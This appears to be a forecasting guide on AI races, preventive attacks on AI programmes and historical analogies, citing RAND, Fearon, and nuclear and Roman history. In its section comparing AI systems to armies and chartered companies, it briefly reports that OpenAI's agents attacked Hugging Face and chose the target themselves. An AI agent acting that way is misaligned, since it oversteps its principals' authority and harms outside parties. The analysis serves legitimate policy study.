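If both countries are careful, neither gains by accelerating. Mutual restraint is stable when c is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 24 here. If c were 10, a country that accelerated alone would get 74, and the two would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Each would do better by accelerating, whatever the other did, although both would prefer mutual restraint.

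The right-hand column shows Tan's result. If its rival accelerates, a country gains 24 by doing the same, however large c is. A great danger therefore makes lasting restraint possible but does not end a race in which both countries have already accelerated. Tan says that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, while he describes a race under way.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the situation a trust dilemma. They argue that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and states put survival first, a race would be extremely dangerous. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise disputes the common argument that each side must build AI because the other will.

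Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, in which careful development may bring better returns before AGI arrives. Suppose c is only 10, too low for restraint to hold in a single round. With a 90 per cent chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, restraint can still last if it yields at least 1.6 more per round than accelerating alone. With a 50 per cent chance, it must yield at least 14 more. So when the danger is smaller than the first mover's gain, restraint is harder for rivals who think AGI is close.

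In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Root, another RAND author, is more pessimistic about repeated rounds. In his one-round game between the United States and China, cooperation produces the most growth, but sabotage is each side's best policy. Repetition, new weapons and the possibility of a first strike all make the rivalry worse. But conditions for cooperation could appear once he adds existential risks that accumulate over time.

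*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that a state may do better by pausing even while its rival races. The paper assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty it illustrates, its formulas give two thresholds. A mutual pause is stable if a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning safely would be good. If it would be at least 8.9 times as bad, a state does better by pausing whatever its rival does. A state that pauses alone still has an 18 per cent chance of winning, and its own system would be safe, so pausing reduces the risk of catastrophe from 15 per cent to about 12.

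The thresholds change when one state has a clear lead. If the stronger state would win 90 per cent of the time when both make the same choice, it should pause whatever its rival does once a catastrophe is about as bad as winning is good. The weaker state should join the pause only if a catastrophe is at least 3.7 times as bad as winning is good, so between those values the stronger state pauses while the weaker one races.

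These results do not show that states would accept a ban. In this model someone always wins the race, so a state that "pauses" is still building superintelligence, but slowly and with complete safety. That is much more attractive than giving it up. The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors, including Aguirre, work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

### One example, several answers

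An example can show where the disagreement comes from. Two rivals compete for a prize worth 100. If either rushes, there is a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which each loses D. If both rush, each has an even chance of winning, and the loser gets nothing. If both hold back, there is no catastrophe and each gets 50.

Suppose first that the rival is certain to race. Racing is then worth 0.9 × 50 − 0.1D and waiting is worth −0.1D, so racing is better by 45 whatever the value of D, as Tan argues.

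If the rival can be relied on to hold back, rushing alone is worth 90 − 0.1D and sharing safely is worth 50. Restraint is then better when D exceeds 400, which is the kind of result Abraham and colleagues found.

Suppose the rival is certain to rush, but a second racer would raise the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 15 per cent, perhaps because each side skips more tests when the other is close behind. Racing is worth 0.85 × 50 − 0.15D and waiting is still worth −0.1D, so waiting is better when D exceeds 850. A state in Roussel and colleagues' model can reduce the danger by pausing alone, so they reach a similar conclusion.

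Danger can also speed up a race. Tan describes a "saviour premium", a developer's extra reason to win when it believes its own system would be safer than its rival's. Suppose one side thinks its own victory would carry a 10 per cent risk and its rival's a 15 per cent risk. If the rival is certain to rush, racing is better than waiting by 45 + 0.025D. This advantage is 70 when D is 1,000, and it grows as the danger grows. If both sides think they are the safer one, both will hurry, even though at least one of them must be wrong.

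Leaders are rarely certain what a rival will do. If the chance of catastrophe is again 10 per cent whether one side rushes or both do, holding back is the better choice when the rival's chance of also holding back is greater than 450/(D + 50).

| Cost of catastrophe to each side (D) | How likely the rival must be to hold back |
|---|---|
| 500 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 43% |
| 2,000 | 22% |
| 10,000 | 4.5% |

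So the greater the danger, the less a side needs to trust its rival to hold back itself. A greater danger makes no difference only when the rival is certain to rush, and Tan's conclusion depends on that certainty.

Better monitoring would help too. If each side could notice a rush immediately and join in, rushing would be worth only 45 − 0.1D, less than the 50 from sharing, even with no danger. Tan warns that monitoring may stop helping near the end of a race, when a state that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system. Sharing the prize more evenly would also weaken the incentive to rush. If the winner received 80 and the loser 20, rivals who trusted each other would hold back at a D of 220 instead of 400.

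A forecaster can't look up D, because nobody can measure a catastrophe and a geopolitical victory in the same units. But the example shows what she needs to find out: whether the loser gets nothing, whether each side can check that the other is holding back, whether a second racer adds to the danger, and what the leaders believe about all three.

### The United States and China

American leaders often talk as if the loser would get nothing. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim, reported in September 2026, that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who in August endorsed measures to speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals. Such statements are partly meant to win votes or favourable rules, so they are weak evidence of what either man expects if America comes second.

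There are good reasons to think the loser would not lose everything. Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that nuclear deterrents would survive superintelligence. If he is right, the winner still could not conquer the loser without risking nuclear retaliation. Abraham and colleagues assume that the second country to adopt AGI also benefits, and note that it might even do better than the first by learning from the first country's work.

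Whether China is racing matters a great deal, because the danger no longer affects the calculation if American leaders are sure that China is racing. Rendall and colleagues observe that China does not yet appear to be doing so in public. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that the United States may be concentrating on building the most advanced models, while China may be concentrating on deploying models widely. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, which set targets for spreading AI through the economy, fits that description.

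Roussel and colleagues report that Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, cited the roadmap as a reason for the United States not to pause alone. A company's roadmap does not show that the state is racing, although the state could take over the work later. A government that was racing would have good reason to hide it, so the lack of public evidence is only moderately reassuring. China does not seem to be in an all-out race yet, but it could probably join one quickly if it believed the United States was about to win. If so, Americans who treat a Chinese rush as certain could help cause it.

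Neither government can easily check whether the other is holding back. Tan suggests monitoring chips and requiring independent safety audits, but the two countries have no agreed system for inspecting each other's data centres. Inspections might also lead them to take more risks. Abraham and colleagues want each side to know whether the other is being careful, but an inspector checking for this would probably also learn a good deal about how capable the other side is. Armstrong and colleagues found that rivals take more risks when they know each other's capabilities.

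It is even harder to establish whether a second racer adds danger. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the risk depends only on the winner's precautions, and Abraham and colleagues assume that one accelerating country is enough to bring the full risk. But a country that loses the race may still deploy its own system. If each system carried an independent 10 per cent risk, deploying both would carry a 19 per cent risk. In the example, waiting would then be better than joining a rival's rush once D exceeded 450. This possibility deserves more attention than the models give it, because it could give a cautious leader a reason to hold back even if a rival rushes.

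Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders increasingly see the danger. They cite warnings by experts, American opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the creation of several national safety institutes. But Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and according to the newspaper report that Rendall and colleagues cite for his remarks, he thinks a smart president is all that is needed to rein in AI. American polls are also very weak evidence of what China's leaders believe. A forecaster should give more weight to what the few people who make these decisions say and do, especially when caution means giving something up.

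Even those people may not act as a single rational player. Roussel and colleagues note that an American president also has to think about elections every four years. A president who expected AGI to arrive after he left office might value an announcement this year more than a safer system in ten years.

### The companies

The two-player models fit companies less well. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments decide how fast development goes, but American companies set much of the pace themselves, and there are several of them. If a company had four rivals and each independently had a 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all four would hold back would be only 66 per cent.

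Companies also know more about their rivals' abilities than governments do, because they publish test scores and sell their systems to anyone who wants to examine them. In most of the cases Armstrong and colleagues considered, this knowledge would encourage a leader with close competitors to take more risks. In 2025, according to Abraham and colleagues, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin urged its AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI.

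So far, though, coming second has still had considerable value. Several companies have customers for similar systems, and one that releases a model a few months late can still sell it. The winner-takes-all assumption would fit only if one company expected to get so far ahead that the others could never catch up. Such a lead is possible if AI takes over AI research.

The saviour premium may matter more among companies than among states. Tan finds the reasoning behind it in statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who have each justified building advanced AI partly by the danger of leaving it to others. He also notes that OpenAI disbanded a superintelligence safety team in 2024, after its leaders resigned. Someone who sincerely believes her company is the most careful may respond to alarming news by working faster. A forecaster who expects such news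 to slow every company could therefore be wrong about those that talk most about safety.

Some of these executives called in 2026 for the industry to slow down together, but the calls alone do not show which kind of race the companies are in. An executive might make such a call because she would hold back if her rivals did, or because she intends to keep racing and would like them to slow down. A company would reveal more by accepting outside checks or delaying a profitable product before its rivals had agreed to do the same.

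Companies have one advantage over states, because a government can make rules for all the companies in its territory. It could require them to put up the deposits Tan proposes, at least for disasters that people would survive. Tan calculates that a deposit would have to be twice what the catastrophe would cost each side in order to remove the incentive to deploy too early, and he accepts that nobody could pay that much to cover the end of civilisation. A smaller deposit would still make a company wait longer, provided its executives expected the government to keep the money.

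## Judging whether a state would attack a rival's AI programme

A state that fears losing a race can also try to stop its rival from finishing. It might recruit an engineer as a saboteur, corrupt the rival's software or bomb its data centres. Political scientists call this a preventive attack, one meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. They have a well-developed theory of when such an attack makes sense, which can be tested against the history of nuclear weapons.

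### Why states usually settle

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys some of what they are fighting over. Suppose two states, Norland and Sudland, dispute territory worth 100. Norland has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 20 from the fighting, whoever won. Fighting is worth 50 to Norland and 10 to Sudland on average, so both would do better with any deal that gives Norland between 50 and 90. The gap between those figures equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting, so such a deal exists however strong either side is.

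The two states may still fail to reach a deal because one has private information. Suppose Sudland thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Norland has a secret weapon that would let it win a war 90 per cent of the time. With the weapon, Norland would fight rather than accept less than 70 of the 100 at stake. If Sudland offers 70, it keeps 30 for certain. If it offers 50, it keeps 50 when Norland has no weapon. When Norland has one, they fight and Sudland loses 10 on average. Offering 50 therefore leaves Sudland with an average of 38, so it makes that offer and accepts a one-in-five risk of war. Norland can't prevent this by announcing that it has the weapon, because it would say the same if it didn't.

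AI makes this kind of secrecy easy. Miles Brundage notes in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that outsiders can estimate how much computing power a country has but find it hard to verify what the country does with it.

A deal can also fail when neither side has any secrets. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell showed that a large, rapid shift in power can be enough to cause this. Suppose the territory yields 100 this year and 100 next year, and a war now would settle who gets both. Attacking is worth 120 to Norland (70 per cent of 200, minus 20). By next year Sudland will have an AI system that makes it unbeatable, so it will be able to take everything. The most it can credibly offer Norland now is all of this year's 100, which is less than 120, so Norland attacks.

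Both sides would prefer a deal that gave Norland 65 each year. Norland would get 130 in total, and Sudland would get 70 instead of the 40 it can expect from war. But Norland knows that Sudland would have no reason to pay next year, which is called the commitment problem.

In practice, Norland would be unsure whether the AI system would work. If it didn't, Norland could still insist on 50 next year, because fighting would be worth that much to it.

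| Chance, in Norland's view, that AI shifts power | Most it can get by waiting | Value of attacking now |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 150 | 120 |
| 50% | 125 | 120 |
| 60% | 120 | 120 |
| 90% | 105 | 120 |

Norland should attack only if it thinks the shift is more than 60 per cent likely. If war would cost it more than 40, it should not attack even if it is certain of the shift. The example assumes that Norland loses only some income by giving in. A government that expected its rival to destroy the country would accept far greater losses from war.

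### The RAND framework

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) applies this reasoning to AGI. *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) quotes the four variables in its framework from a later version published by RAND.

The first factor is how much the state expects the rival's programme to shift power. The state has more reason to attack if it expects the shift to be large, quick and lasting. A state that is behind has time to catch up if armies and businesses take years to put AI to use, but it may not if AI systems can rapidly improve themselves.

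The second variable is how well an attack would work. A strike that delays a rival by six months leaves the attacker with the same problem six months later, unless it can use the time to negotiate or overtake the rival. The third is the harm the attacker risks, including retaliation and a wider war. The fourth is whether leaders think conflict is coming anyway, or expect the rival to make intolerable demands once it is stronger. The United States was not tempted to attack when Britain tested its first atomic bomb in 1952, because few Americans expected to fight Britain.

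Burdette and Demelash use three scenarios to examine how these pressures might lead to war. They conclude that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. This may be because a state with AGI knows what the technology can do and may have new weapons, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on guesses about a system that does not exist yet. A forecast that treats only the lagging state as a possible attacker would therefore miss the case they consider more likely.

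Leaders' beliefs about AGI can considerably change the odds of an attack. According to the RAND version, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Clark points out that teaching leaders how powerful AGI could be might therefore make them more dangerous.

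These beliefs seem weaker in China, where AGI is not yet the AI community's main goal, according to *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) by CNAS, a Washington think tank. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. This makes a Chinese attack less likely for now, but one startling American success could quickly change their minds.

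A state might see a private company's AI success as a gain in its rival's power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's achievements as an extension of American state power.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that the threat of attack could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that bids for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so it has a reason not to try. The rivals would start with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only if those failed. The three think the major powers are already in this position, because AI projects are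 fairly easy to disrupt.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, objects that the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. It also argues that neither is likely to have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war, partly because no event as visible as a missile test would show when to attack, and nobody knows which training run would be the one to stop.

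IAPS is more confident about intelligence gathering. It expects China to follow American AI closely and thinks American projects probably lack the security to prevent this. But a spy who copies a company's test results still may not be able to tell her government whether the next system will be decisive, because the company may not know either.

Sabotage also has to be visible to deter anyone. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that an attacker might be able to hide a cyberattack, act of sabotage or assassination, which makes it hard to threaten punishment. The same secrecy would weaken MAIM, because engineers who blame a ruined training run on faulty chips will start again. States therefore seem much more likely to attempt covert sabotage than to achieve stable deterrence through it.

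American discussion of an attack has become more open. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, a report from the think tank CNAS suggests that cyberattacks on a leading state's AGI might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and calls missiles and bombs the most dangerous option. The headline goes further than the report, which recommends an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, called the idea a fantasy that China would not allow to succeed. A think tank's list of options is weak evidence of what a president would do, but it may have more effect on Chinese planners, who have to consider that the president might agree with it.

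### Whether nuclear weapons would still protect the loser

If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrents would survive superintelligence, a country that is losing the AI race has much less reason to attack, and attacking that country remains extremely dangerous. His argument therefore affects two of the RAND variables.

He stresses how many things would have to go right in a disarming first strike. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same time, without having rehearsed the whole operation. If the strike depended on 1,000 independent steps that each worked 99.9 per cent of the time, all of them would work only 37 per cent of the time. The attacker could improve those odds with backups, though decoys would worsen them. The defender could also choose some of its moves by tossing coins in private, so that no AI system could predict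 them.

Fearon compares conventional war to wrestling, where the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, where each side bids by accepting risk and the side that cares more can bid higher. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. He thinks leaders are unlikely to plan a nuclear first strike merely because AI has made one more likely to succeed. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

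Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are less sure that the deterrent would survive, but they think AI might struggle to disable simple, scattered weapons without network connections. They suggest that frightened governments might let more people order a launch, or build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically. Either measure would make a deliberate attack less attractive and an accidental nuclear war more likely. If deterrence does hold, they expect a state with AGI to fight more proxy wars, since its rivals would not risk their own cities over a distant ally. A forecast of "war caused by AI" would have to treat deliberate attack, accidental nuclear war and proxy war separately.

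### Restraint and riding it out

Patell and Guest propose addressing the commitment problem directly, by having the United States try to show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, even if it could. A public promise is a start, but breaking it would have to hurt the country more than dominating everyone else would benefit it, and few promises are that damaging to break. Intentions can also change, because today's president can't guarantee what the next one will do, and power may change the person who holds it.

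Patell and Guest accept that reassurance is very hard if a rival is certain that America will gain a decisive advantage, but easier if the rival has doubts. In the example above, Norland attacks at 90 per cent but not at 50, so an American promise might only have to lower a rival's estimate part of the way. They also discuss measures that would make aggression difficult as well as damaging to the aggressor, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI systems follow.

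*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States rely on resilience instead, by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing to counter whatever weapons a rival's AI produces. Burdette and Demelash similarly recommend spreading AI work across many protected data centres, with spare capacity. Resilience reduces what an attacker can achieve and doesn't depend on trust. But a rival that sees America's data centres becoming harder to hit might decide to attack before the work is finished.

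As with the companies' calls for a slowdown, actions that take a lot of time and money are better evidence than announcements. A president could announce restraint in an afternoon, but moving half the country's AI computing capacity would take years and would be visible in satellite images.

### Why America did not attack in the 1940s

After 1945 the United States was in much the same position as Norland. It alone had atomic bombs, it expected the Soviet Union to build them, and the two countries were becoming enemies. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy an unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy.

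The United States did not attack the Soviet Union, and it had strong military reasons not to. It had only about nine atomic bombs in 1946 and about 50 in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon examined a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They concluded that the bombing would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would neither force a surrender nor seriously weaken the Soviet army's ability to advance into Western Europe.

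American officials also thought they had more time than they did. In July 1949 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would most likely have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one eight weeks later, on 29 August.

The debate over preventive war then intensified. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace, and the administration disowned the speech. That September the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic sites in a week. NSC 68, a major review of American strategy that year, rejected preventive war, partly because a first blow would probably not be decisive and would be repugnant to many Americans. In 1953 President Eisenhower privately wondered whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the most favourable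 moment, but his government formally ruled out preventive war the following year.

This record fits the RAND framework fairly well, since an attack would have been costly and unlikely to work. It doesn't show how much moral objections mattered, because there were also military reasons not to attack. It is evidence against assuming that a state with a monopoly will fight to keep it. It also suggests that a state may let its opportunity pass because it misjudges how soon its rival will succeed.

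### The record of attacks on nuclear programmes

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, 2010) examines cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a government attacked a nuclear programme or seriously considered doing so. States were more likely to attack, or consider it, if they had fought the target before, if the target was highly autocratic and if the two had very different foreign policy interests. Governments that felt threatened enough were willing to accept serious consequences for attacking.

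The best-known cases from that period and since include these:

| Years | Target | Potential attacker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942–45 | Germany | The Allies | Commandos and bombers hit a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway |
| 1963–64 | China | United States | Officials studied an attack but decided against it |
| 1969 | China | Soviet Union | Moscow hinted at an attack but did not launch one |
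| 1981 | Iraq | Israel | Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor |
| Early 1980s | Pakistan | India | India considered an attack but held back |
| 1994 | North Korea | United States | Officials prepared for a strike, then made a deal |
| 2007 | Syria | Israel | Israel destroyed a reactor |
| 2025 and 2026 | Iran | Israel and the United States | Both bombed nuclear sites |

In 1963, the United States studied an attack on China's nuclear programme, ten years after the two countries had fought in Korea. China was also autocratic and hostile, so all three of Fuhrmann and Kreps's conditions applied, yet the United States did not attack. The conditions help a forecaster identify states that might attack, but most of those states don't.

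Since 1945, states have bombed a nuclear programme outside an existing war on four clear occasions, in 1981, 2007, June 2025 and February 2026. Counting American strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998 would make six. That is one attack worldwide every 14 to 20 years, depending on the count.

But this class is a poor match for the United States and China, because none of those targets had nuclear weapons. Nuclear-armed states have a combined history of more than 500 country-years, and in that time no state has openly bombed a nuclear-armed state's weapons programme to stop it from becoming stronger. (Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, but during a war.) If the risk had been 0.5 per cent per country each year, and the years were independent, the chance of no such attack in 500 country-years would have been about 8 per cent. The true rate has therefore probably been lower,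 at least for technologies that did not threaten the nuclear deterrent.

Nuclear weapons may deter bombing much better than they deter covert cyberattacks. NEI Magazine's *Natanz strikes continue* describes how Stuxnet, a computer virus used in a joint American and Israeli operation, destroyed roughly 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2010. Reuters reported in 2015 that the United States had tried a similar attack on North Korea, which had already tested nuclear weapons, but had failed to gain access.

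### What the strikes on Iran add

Israel attacked Natanz and dozens of other targets on 13 June 2025, and American bombers joined the campaign nine days later. According to CSIS's *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran's Nuclear Program*, the strikes decimated the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, and Iran made no significant effort to restore them. Kyiv Post's *Iran Says Natanz Nuclear Site Hit in US-Israeli Strikes* reports that satellite images from early February 2026 showed new roofs at Natanz and Isfahan. The two accounts may both be right, because a new roof can conceal salvage work as well as rebuilding.

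Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, about eight months after the first campaign. Nuclear talks were still under way, as the title of Arms Control Association's *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* indicates. Ongoing talks are therefore only a modest reason to lower the estimated probability of an attack. Trump also said that the strikes offered Iranians a chance to overthrow their government, so stopping the nuclear programme was not the only aim.

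Two campaigns against Iran's nuclear programme left doubt about how much of it survived. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* says it is unclear whether Iran moved its highly enriched uranium out of Fordow during the eight days between Israel's first attack and the American strike there. In March 2026 Rafael Grossi, who heads the UN's nuclear inspectorate, told Michigan Public (2026) that the attacks had knocked down the "most advanced parts" of the programme but that much more remained. Bombing might delay an AI programme for even less time, because a state could copy an AI system's files to another building much faster than Iran could move uranium, although replacing tens of thousands of advanced chips would take longer than copying files.

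The same war brought the first attack on big cloud data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that on 1 March drones directly struck two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the outages affected services such as banking and payments. Iran was retaliating in a war, and there is no sign that it was trying to stop an AI programme. But the attack showed that a middle power can hit American-owned data centres abroad. A rival unwilling to bomb a data centre in the United States might consider sabotaging an American company's data centre in the Gulf.

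### What should change the estimate

A forecaster should ask separately about covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and military strikes, and about targets inside the rival's territory and abroad. The historical record gives a very low starting probability for an open strike on a nuclear power's homeland and a much higher one for attempted sabotage. Much of that sabotage might never become public, so a question about it needs a rule for resolving cases that no government admits.

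The estimated probability of any kind of attack should rise if the leaders who would order it, not just commentators, start describing a rival's AI as a threat to national survival. It should rise further if they set a specific limit, such as a maximum size for the rival's training runs, and then move forces or warn their own companies to expect retaliation. A sudden advance that the rival keeps to itself should also raise the estimate, particularly during a crisis over Taiwan, when both sides might already think war was likely.

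If most of a country's best chips sit in three large data centres, a few missiles or one well-placed saboteur could also do great damage. The estimated chance of an attack should fall as the country spreads its chips out. It should also fall as other countries obtain similar systems, because an attacker would then have to stop several programmes at once. Slow adoption by armies should lower it too, because the weaker side has time to respond.

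Changes in nuclear forces are harder to interpret. New submarines or better-protected launchers make a country more dangerous to attack, but a government that builds them in a hurry may be acting out of fear. Diplomatic contact should somewhat lower the estimated chance of an attack. CNAS reports that American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. If either government used the channel to explain an alarming test or accident before the other had to guess what had happened, that would be stronger evidence of a lower risk than the channel's existence.

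## Choosing and weighing historical analogies

Forecasters can't count past struggles over machines more capable than their owners, as they can count past attacks on nuclear programmes, so they turn to analogies. One person says that AI companies will end up like the East India Company, and another that a ruler who relies on AI for protection will share the fate of the Roman emperors murdered by their own guards. An analogy of this kind is a reference class with one member. A forecaster can use it to decide what to look for, but not to estimate how often an outcome occurs.

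### A procedure

A forecaster is less likely to fool herself if she works through an analogy in writing.

1. State what the analogy is meant to predict. "AI is the new atomic bomb" could mean that governments will take it over, that rivals will race for it or that nobody will dare to use it. She should choose one and turn it into a question that someone can score.
2. List the features that produced the outcome. One test is to imagine the case without a feature and ask whether events would have gone the same way. The guards who sold the Roman throne had a fortified camp beside the capital and no rival force nearby. Without those advantages they would have had nothing to sell.
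3. Check which of the features are present now, and note the evidence for each.
4. Look for cases that had the same features and turned out differently. This should take at least as long as reading about the first case.
5. Set a weight, meaning how far the analogy may pull the estimate away from the base rate.

Most people skip the fourth step, because they usually first hear of an analogy from someone who is using it to win an argument.

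### Instruments that obey and instruments that act

A ruler who uses an army has to keep it content as well as defeat his enemies, because the army can demand higher pay or open the gates to his rival. A chartered company, to which a government grants special powers, can likewise start a war that the government never wanted. Bombs can't act on their own, so people who compete for them have only one another to worry about.

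AI systems are more like armies and companies than bombs. An AI system has to interpret its instructions, and it can refuse them or argue with the person who gave them. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they chose the target themselves, which no bomb has ever done. But an owner can copy or retrain an AI system, which no ruler could do with a regiment. And if Forethought is right that a leader could have AI that reliably obeys him, bombs may be the better guide to how people would compete for it. Forecasters should give more weight to armies and companies the more they doubt that a system will obey.

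### Who should hold the bomb

The American contest over custody of nuclear weapons concerned a technology that could not act on its own. In October 1945 President Truman urged Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill, which the War Department had drafted. It would have allowed serving military officers to sit on the commission in charge of atomic energy and to run it from day to day. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, General Groves testified for the bill, and the physicists Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer found it acceptable, but many scientists in the wartime laboratories did not. The Nuclear Museum describes how the Chicago group recruited a law professor, Edward Levi, to argue against it.

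The scientists' side won when Congress passed a rival bill by Senator Brien McMahon, which became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and gave the weapons to a commission of five civilians. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that the law did not specify who could use the weapons. It did let the president order the commission to deliver them to the armed forces whenever he thought national defence required it.

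The armed forces soon began asking Truman for custody of the atomic bombs. The Pentagon's own account, the *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), sets out the arguments. Officers said that they needed the bombs at once in an emergency and could not rely on weapons they had never handled. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientists replied that the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain. In July 1948, four weeks after the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin, the defense secretary asked Truman to transfer the stockpile. Truman refused and said publicly that custody belonged with civilians.

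Anyone reading the newspapers that month could have concluded that the matter was closed. But the military had started training its own technicians, and the commission had come to depend on them. At one storage site there were eleven commission employees and about 500 military personnel. The weapons then changed hands in stages:

| Year | What the military gained |
|---|---|
| 1950 | Bomb parts without nuclear components, for bases and ships overseas |
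| 1951 | The first nuclear components, which went to Guam |
| 1952 | A right in principle to all weapons overseas, and to as many at home as readiness required |
| 1955 | Large numbers of weapons at its bases, except those above 600 kilotons |
| 1959 | All weapons at its bases, whatever their size |

Even the exception for the largest weapons had weakened before 1959. From 1957, military officers served as the commission's custodians at these bases, so the civilian commission relied on military officers to guard the bombs against the military.

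An informed observer in 1946 could have predicted that the armed forces would keep asking for custody of atomic weapons and that a war would help them get it. The observer could also have seen that the president alone could grant the request without a new law. The timing would have been harder to predict. Even Gordon Dean, the Atomic Energy Commission's chairman, learned of the 1951 request only by chance, and when he called the White House he found that Truman had already made up his mind. *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, calls the transfer "a break in civilian custody of weapons".

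The size of the nuclear stockpile would also have surprised her. It grew from about 13 weapons in 1947 to more than 12,000 in 1959, far more than a small civilian staff could look after. But many supporters of civilian control were wrong to see the issue as a choice between war and peace, because the military held the weapons but still needed the president's authority to use them, although Eisenhower gave some of that authority in advance for air defence. A forecaster should therefore ask separately who will hold an AI system and who will be allowed to use it.

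The analogy between nuclear bombs and AI fails in several ways. Officials could count bombs and lock them in a bunker, but a thief can copy an AI model without removing the original. The government owned every American bomb from the start, whereas private companies own the leading AI systems and sell access to millions of customers.

### The guards who sold an empire

The Praetorian Guard protected Roman emperors, and anyone who wanted the throne had to deal with it. *Roman History* (Cassius Dio, 1927) contains the fullest account of what the Guard did in AD 193. Dio was a senator and was in Rome at the time.

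Plotters murdered the emperor Commodus on the last night of 192. His successor, Pertinax, won over the guards by promising them 12,000 sesterces each, but found only one million in the treasury, enough to pay 83 of them. He raised the rest by auctioning Commodus's possessions. But he also stopped the guards' looting and boasted that he had paid them as much as earlier emperors had, though Marcus Aurelius and his co-emperor had given each guard about 20,000. Two hundred guardsmen marched into the palace and killed him 87 days into his reign.

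Two men then bid for the throne at the guards' camp. Sulpicianus, Pertinax's father-in-law, was inside, and Didius Julianus, a rich senator, stood at the gate. Soldiers carried the offers between them. When the price reached 20,000 sesterces per guard, Julianus raised it by 5,000 in a single bid. He also warned the guards that Sulpicianus might avenge Pertinax, and they let Julianus in.

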